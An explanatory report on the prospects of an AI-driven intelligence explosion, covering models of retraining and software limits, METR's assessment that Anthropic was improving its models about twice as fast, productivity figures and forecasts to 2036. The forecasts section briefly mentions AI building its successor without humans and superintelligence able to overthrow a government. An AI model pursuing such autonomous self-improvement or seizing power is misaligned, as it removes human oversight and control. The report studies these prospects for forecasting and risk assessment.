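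They could do so by using some of the gains in training efficiency to shorten training rather than to improve the model. Forethought's middle estimate is that software has to double about five times for the pace of research to double. Using one more doubling to halve the training time raises this to six, so retraining slows the acceleration by only about a fifth.

Retraining causes a much longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simple models, capability reaches infinity after 5 months if every improvement takes effect at once. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30. Real capability would hit some limit first, so the differences between these figures matter more than the figures themselves.

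Cutting a run from three months to one day would use up a 90-fold gain in efficiency, or six and a half doublings, and the company would have to spread the work over many more chips. Some calculations have to wait for earlier ones, and a person or a program has to test the new model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that such testing may require more resources over time, and that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. Cutting a run from three months to one month therefore looks realistic, but cutting it to minutes does not.

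Post-training improvements, such as fine-tuning or a more efficient way of running the model, can help with research soon after their discovery, without the wait for a new base model. Forethought acknowledges that large gains of this kind could make an explosion much faster than its models of retraining imply. But these gains may shrink quickly while the base model stays the same.

The quickest loop changes only the harness, the instructions, tools and control programs around a model. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), AI agents faced 30 artificial machine-learning research tasks. After a few rounds of revision, agents set to reason briefly outperformed agents set to reason as long as possible, at up to 60 per cent lower cost. *PluginRSI* (2026) tested a system that keeps useful tools from earlier rounds. After two rounds, it solved 69 per cent of unseen tasks, compared with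 65 per cent without reusing tools.

A few rounds of improvement are easier to achieve than a long series. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that gains must shrink to zero if the quality score has a maximum, and that choosing the best of several agents can't exceed the best agent's own ceiling. A majority vote could exceed it only if the agents failed on different tasks. In the experiment, the agents came from one model family and tended to fail on the same tasks, so the majority was wrong on 23 of 55. Gains also levelled off in 401 real working sessions, but the same happened in 9,395 sessions from before AI, so the cause is unclear.

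Ord likewise expects that a fixed AI model that keeps redesigning its harness will soon run out of improvements. Loops that take seconds cover a small part of what makes AI better at research, and slower loops set the pace for the rest. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a different mathematical model, in which a small gain in AI's research ability produces a further gain one development cycle later. If each gain produces another 1.5 times as large, the gains can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles, however many researchers or chips the company adds.

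Ord therefore thinks it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. The growth rate would climb while AI took over the work and generation times fell. Once generation times could fall no further, capability would grow exponentially, much faster than before, and later level off. The middle phase could be overwhelming even without further acceleration, because a steady ten times the earlier pace would produce a decade of progress each year.

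### An estimate in years of progress

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to put numbers on the speed and the size. The scenario begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that each think 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed, nobody pauses the work to check it, and better software enlarges the AI workforce in proportion. Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

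| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Elasticity of the pace with respect to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A "year of progress" here includes gains from extra chips, which they credit with half of recent progress. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements. For scale, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart, as were ChatGPT and o3, an early reasoning model.

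The model gives a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of progress fit into one year, which Davidson and Houlden round to 60. The chance of fitting ten years into one is 18 per cent. They think fitting thirty years into one would require either a radically new approach to AI or implausibly large gains in efficiency.

Much of the headline result comes from the first parameter, the initial speed-up. Making six years of software improvements in one year requires a sixfold pace, and about 60 per cent of the range assumed for the initial speed-up is above six. The table compares the model's results with what the same range would give if the pace stayed constant after the initial jump and software could improve without limit.

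| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden's model | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a whole year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down or hit a limit roughly cancel out. The feedback loop matters much more for the short, extreme bursts in the last two rows. The model also gives a chance of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates at all after the initial jump. This result is separate from the first, and the two are close only by coincidence.

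The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Five AI researchers estimated that overall software progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 10. Their answers about separate sources of improvement implied a 28-fold speed-up, and a simple economic formula gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. But the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experimental compute. At the value of 0.71 discussed earlier, the maximum speed-up would be less than sixfold, and a company could not fit three years of progress into one by adding labour alone.

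The median for r depends on judgement too. Davidson and Houlden raise the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 to 4 and then lower it to 1.2, much as Eth and Davidson did. They acknowledge "massive uncertainties" in every parameter and advise readers to trust at most one significant figure.

A version of the model that includes retraining gives almost the same results. A version with gradual automation raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 per cent, but it also assumes higher returns and more distant limits. All these percentages are conditional on full automation, so none is the probability of an explosion by 2036.

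### The limits of software

The least certain number in the model is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10<sup>28</sup>. AI training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They widen this figure to a range of 100 to 1,000,000.

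Davidson and Houlden next estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. The brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> connections but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in thirty years, far less per connection than developers would give a language model of that size. People also spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to AI research, and they can't copy what they know directly into another brain. Davidson and Houlden guess a factor for each handicap, and multiplying these gives a total between 10<sup>4</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>. They cut the upper figure to 10<sup>10</sup> because it seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

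Together, the two steps leave room for efficiency to improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, which is slightly less than three factors of ten. Even the low end of the range is therefore about twice as many factors of ten as AI developers achieved in those seven years.

Physical limits leave AI a great deal of room to improve. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) places the theoretical limits on energy efficiency far beyond current hardware. But a software explosion would have to run on existing chips, and it could stall much earlier. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be far from the best possible algorithm, and that training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, especially things people never put into words. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks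 won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI above the human level would have to produce better data than any that exists, and that this would slow an explosion but not stop it.

Some measures could reach infinity while AI still had obvious weaknesses. An infinite time horizon, for example, would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task tested. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality.

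### What would carry AI far beyond people

How far an explosion goes depends on both its speed and how long that speed lasts. At ten times the usual pace, three months would yield two and a half years of progress, and eighteen months would yield fifteen years.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. At the median values, r drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, which is less than two years' worth of progress. Most of the burst then comes from the initial jump, and the pace declines from there. The model generally produces ten years of progress in one year only if the limits are more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns stay high until software is close to them.

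Stronger feedback can't push capability past a nearby limit. In Burtsev's simulations, which use invented values, capability takes 53 years to rise from half of its maximum to four-fifths. Making the feedback thirty times as strong cuts that to less than six months but doesn't change the maximum. A new kind of network or training method could raise the maximum and set off another burst of progress. The most important question about a fast automated laboratory would therefore be whether it could find successors to its own methods, as people found the Transformer, or only refine the ones it started with.

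Even if a burst of progress faded, AI could end up well above human ability, because the burst would start from AI that already matched expert researchers. Davidson and Houlden cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of what six years of progress would add. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

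## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

By late 2026 no company had automated its research, but AI was doing enough of the work to speed it up. The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which let METR's evaluators examine its internal records and interview its staff. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

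### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. The data METR reviewed covered unreleased models as well as public ones. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

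The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Between March 2024 and October 2025, Anthropic's models gained roughly 15 points a year. Since then they have gained about 29 a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). This is a large increase, but well short of an intelligence explosion.

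Bot Mutiny reports that METR is less certain than the interval suggests and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Other ways of analysing the same benchmark data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

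METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

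AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's estimate covers only capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work.

Outsiders can check the benchmark calculation but not much else. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw internal evidence that it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit and its analysis of bottlenecks, although METR could say that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible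 interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to weigh it.

The process had other limits. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and safety work. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. These limits give no reason to think the estimate is biased in a particular direction, but they do mean that the 80 per cent figure is the opinion of well-informed people rather than a measurement that others can dispute, as the 1.9 is.

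### A lasting acceleration or a single jump

The argument over how much AI was speeding up AI research began months before METR's report. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's estimate of how much progress had sped up depended heavily on which model marked the start of the faster trend. Progress was 1.86 times the old rate if the trend started at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it started at Opus 4.6, the next model.

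The sceptical reading is that Mythos scored higher simply because it was a larger model. Anthropic had put more compute into a new class above Opus, which would raise scores once before they returned to something like the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models fit this account but argues that it fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Their scores kept climbing faster than the old trend, and adding the recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

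A jump and a lasting acceleration could both have happened. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, the acceleration is real, but extending the 1.9 figure into 2027 would count a one-time gain as if it happened every year. METR's data cover too few models to rule this out.

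A more basic objection is that the index can show AI improving twice as fast only if every point on it stands for the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Ten points gained in 2026 might be a larger or smaller improvement than ten points gained in 2024, and nobody knows how the two compare.

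The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. This is only partly reassuring about the feedback loop, because programming is a large part of AI research.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when the automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

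Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

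METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had kept its rating of the risk at "low", but with less conviction than before, because models had become too good for its best tests.

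In an S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Soon afterwards, in an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's figures show that observed progress had crossed the threshold too.

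The policy applies the same threshold to observed and expected acceleration. As evidence, though, Anthropic's announcement is a forecast by people with better data than anyone outside the company, not a second measurement of a doubled pace.

### Counting code and asking staff

Companies more often publish figures on how much work AI does. These are easier to collect but much harder to interpret. According to besthub.dev's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?*, which summarises an essay by Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase by May 2026. A typical engineer was adding code about eight times as often as in 2024.

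In a July note, METR (2026) used the Cobb–Douglas formula to estimate how much an eightfold rise in code might increase research output. If researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, their output would rise by a factor of only 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. Some METR staff dispute the assumptions, including that each line of code is as useful as it was before.

That assumption is doubtful. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking to be worth anything, and writing code took no time, researchers could spend all their time thinking instead of half of it, but they would produce only twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise would then mean that at least three-quarters of the code was of little value. The truth is probably in between. Once code is quick to write, a team that used to test only its most promising idea can test ten, and the nine extra tests are useful,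 but usually less so than the first.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes better measures, which track how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic put the share of work that AI did with only high-level human supervision at 1 per cent in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. This is the fastest change in any of the published figures, but it too measures shares of work, not speed. If people had handed over 26 per cent of their work, measured by the time it used to take, and carried on with the rest as before, they would get through 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent.

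People's estimates of how much faster they work with AI have been unreliable. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The trial provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026, which are far more capable. Repeating it has become difficult because fewer developers are willing to work without AI as the tools improve. When METR (2026) ran a follow-up, some developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original, which may have put off other developers. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably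 a lower bound on the benefit, and that it was missing data on the most active users of AI.

Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the earlier one. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May said AI made them work three times as fast, at the median, but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected this gap. A programmer who uses AI to build a polished chart in ten minutes instead of three hours has worked eighteen times as fast, but the chart may have little value. Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, the period when the trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The trial involved different people and tasks, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

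Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. In its review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the model assessed in the report posed very little risk of automating research, but for other reasons, such as its own tests.

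### From faster researchers to faster progress

In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. The company added that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises both claims, mainly because Anthropic had not explained what "four times as productive" meant.

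The phrase could mean that AI was as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. It could mean that AI was as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because a larger staff duplicates work and has to coordinate. Or it could mean that the past week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, though much of it might be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the first meaning was very unlikely to be true of Mythos Preview. Its best guess for the speed-up in that sense was about 1.55 times.

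To convert a speed-up of the staff into a speed-up of progress, Redwood Research uses a simple formula:

software progress = L<sup>0.55</sup> × E<sup>0.45</sup>

L is the speed at which staff work and E is the amount of experimental compute, both relative to what they would have been without AI. Software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs account for the rest, so the multiplier on overall progress is two-thirds of the software multiplier plus one-third. The table assumes no extra compute (E = 1).

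| Speed of staff | Software progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's guess for April) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's reported figure) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 times | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 40 times (ten times Anthropic's reported figure) | 7.6 | 5.4 |

A fivefold speed-up would therefore be enough to double the pace, and a fortyfold one would far more than double it. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and with those values a fourfold speed-up would multiply the overall pace by 1.3 or 2.1. But no plausible exponent is consistent with Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace would need a fortyfold speed-up, unless its survey measured something other than the speed of work. Redwood Research suspects that the survey mostly captured the general mood.

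Cotra runs the calculation in reverse, starting from METR's finding that the overall pace had doubled. With slightly different exponents, this implies that staff had sped up four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. Their agreement with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain and self-reports have been too high before.

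Anthropic's researchers would need a smaller speedup to double the overall pace of progress if the company also gave them more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it had every reason to do so, because researchers who can write code for ten ideas a day need compute to test them. If labour and experimental compute both rise by a factor K, software progress rises by K<sup>0.55</sup> × K<sup>0.45</sup> = K. Doubling the overall pace then requires a K of 2.5, so staff would need to work 2.5 times as fast, compared with 5.3 times as fast without the extra compute.

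This also lowers AI's share of the acceleration. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in proportion to the exponents attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to extra experimental compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument is about the chips used for experiments. Perhaps METR attributed those experiments to AI because nobody would have run them without AI.

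Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts. Tadepalli also assumes that each unit of compute costs the same however much researchers use, but in practice they must take chips away from training and paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share would reach 80 per cent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute use. That is a steep rise, though perhaps not impossible for a company already short of chips.

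A software intelligence explosion would happen with a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is the relevant one. If AI deserves only 44 per cent of the credit, AI without the extra chips would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.4 times the old rate instead of 1.7.

### Time horizons and the shortage of hard tests

The most widely used measure outside the companies is the time horizon. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

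The earlier trend was a doubling every seven months, so the pace has nearly doubled (7 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.9). This may support the figure from Anthropic's index less than it appears to, because much of the fall from seven months to 3.6 could have come before AI was giving researchers much help. Anthropic was already citing a doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*, and Epoch AI traced an earlier step up in capabilities to reasoning models, which people invented.

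A small set of models can also mislead, because the choice of models can decide whether progress appears to be speeding up. Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its own models. Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. Task length doubled four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Progress seems to have slowed, probably because Opus 3 was weak for its time at this kind of task, which makes the first year's gain look too large.

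Measurement also gets harder as models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, METR can't tell from its score whether it could handle tasks of twenty hours or two hundred, so METR has to write longer tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the current rate, models would be able to do nearly all of those tasks within months. Anthropic has the same problem with its internal benchmarks, which is a reason to expect the next estimate of Anthropic's pace to be less certain than METR's.

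A model with a 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers cannot necessarily do 27 hours of a researcher's ordinary work, because much of that work is deciding what would count as a good answer.

### The break-even test

A doubled pace does not show that the loop could keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration by checking whether each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate a gain of only about 9 per cent a point, based on the speed-ups that engineers had reported since coding agents came out.

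An example with round numbers shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds five points to the index but also halves the percentage growth that the same research effort yields, because ideas become harder to find. To keep growth steady, those five points have to double research productivity, so each point has to add about 15 per cent (2<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 1.15). If each point adds only 9 per cent, five points multiply productivity by 1.09<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.54, and each doubling of efficiency reduces the growth rate to 1.54 ÷ 2 = 77 per cent of its previous level.

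Cunningham and colleagues published this in September, before METR's reports. The calculation can now be updated with METR's finding that Anthropic was gaining about 29 points a year. If points on Anthropic's index are about the same size as points on Epoch AI's, a return of 9 per cent per point would multiply research productivity by 1.09<sup>29</sup>, or about 12, in a year, which happens to match the speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Break-even would have required productivity to rise by a factor of 1.15<sup>29</sup>, or about 58.

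The table repeats the calculation with the other estimates. Anthropic gained about 17 points in the seven months after it announced Mythos Preview.

| Assumed rise in research productivity | Index points gained | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 12 times in a year (staff reports) | 29 | 9% |
| From 4 to 12 times since Mythos Preview (staff reports) | 17 | 7% |
| From 1.55 to 10 times since Mythos Preview (Redwood Research, then Cotra) | 17 | 12% |
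| From 1 to 2.5 times in a year (if experimental compute grew in step) | 29 | 3% |

None of these reaches 15 per cent. METR's findings therefore don't overturn the conclusion that the loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Anthropic's progress could nevertheless double in speed, because the company was also adding chips and staff, and AI was making both more productive. With a loop this weak, progress would have slowed if the company had stopped adding chips and staff.

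However, Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and the 12 per cent row suggests it may have moved closer to the threshold during 2026. The table's rows also combine numbers that may describe different kinds of speed-up, and the threshold is as uncertain as the estimates. If a doubling of algorithmic efficiency added seven index points instead of five, break-even would need only about 10 per cent a point, and the loop might already have reached it. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the numbers they most need. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

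## How likely an explosion is by 2036

Published forecasts of whether the feedback loop will get past break-even in the next ten years look hard to reconcile. For the years to the end of 2028 alone, they range from 8 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Much of the conflict arises because forecasters are estimating the probabilities of different events.

Four events are easy to confuse: human-level AI, full automation of AI research, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion. Human-level AI can do nearly all the mental work that people can. AI systems might fully automate AI research before they reach human level, while they are still worse than people at law or teaching. A high probability of one of these events doesn't imply a high probability of the others.

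### Surveys and interviews

The survey question closest to an intelligence explosion comes from a pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. It concerned effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting other kinds of event, estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

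A tripled pace is a borderline case of an explosion. It could also have any cause, including a rapid increase in new chips, though both groups thought a large acceleration in chips was unlikely.

When the participants then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5 per cent. But the experts thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They apparently thought AI could beat researchers on such projects and still be far from able to replace them.

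METR warns that the sample was tiny and that some participants seem to have understood the question differently. The answers date from August 2025, and METR has since found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes 8 per cent look low. However, the latest period that qualifies runs from January 2027 to December 2028, so the pace would have to triple almost immediately, or far more than triple in 2028.

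The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent and the experts' was above 18 per cent. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

Field and colleagues asked mainly for reasons rather than probabilities. They invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 agreed to an interview: seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Sixteen interviews also included technical reasons for doubting explosive growth, which is consistent with the widespread concern because people can worry about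 something they think is unlikely.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. People who expect research to be automated tend to join the companies, which have investors to impress, and one student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviewers found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven through papers on related subjects. The count of twenty is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

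### Individual forecasts

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, there would be AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports a figure of 30 per cent by 2027. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that AI research is mostly unglamorous engineering, and that AI had become very good at it. The best score on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. AI was weaker at fine-tuning small models, where the best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the versions made by human researchers.

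Clark thinks that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but that it could still advance itself without them, though more slowly. His forecast could therefore come true without an explosion. By October, he thought it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). That describes the present and is too vague to check against any of the four events.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI research to be fully automated soon, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. An intelligence explosion would follow, as automated research compressed so much progress into one year that AI would reach human level in every field, equal to the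 best experts, by 2030.

Patel's main reasons were METR's findings at Anthropic and AI's progress in fields where computers can check answers. The second reason is weaker for AI research than for mathematics, because many research ideas need slow, expensive experiments. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models were less productive because they learned poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could take over all office work.

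In a debate published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If both of Erdil's estimates were about the same event, a straight line between them would give roughly 40 per cent by the end of 2036.

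The most alarming figure comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nothing slows AI down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Nearest event | Probability |
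|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | Borderline explosion | 8% |
| Experts, August 2025 | The same | Borderline explosion | 20% |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | Full automation | Over 60% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Explosion and human-level AI | About 20% |
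| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Explosion and human-level AI | Over 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI could overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows it | Beyond human-level AI | About 33% |

Somebody could accept both Clark's 60 per cent for automation by the end of 2028 and Erdil's 20 per cent for an explosion by thinking that automation has about a one-in-three chance of leading to an explosion in time. None of these people gave a probability for self-sustaining acceleration, although a software explosion depends on it.

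### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-known timetable for an explosion is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI surpasses human programmers in early 2027, takes over AI research later that year, and is far more capable than people by year's end. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that median had moved to 2028 by publication, but Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

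Some newspapers later exaggerated how much Kokotajlo had changed his mind by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, a demanding version of human-level AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
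|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
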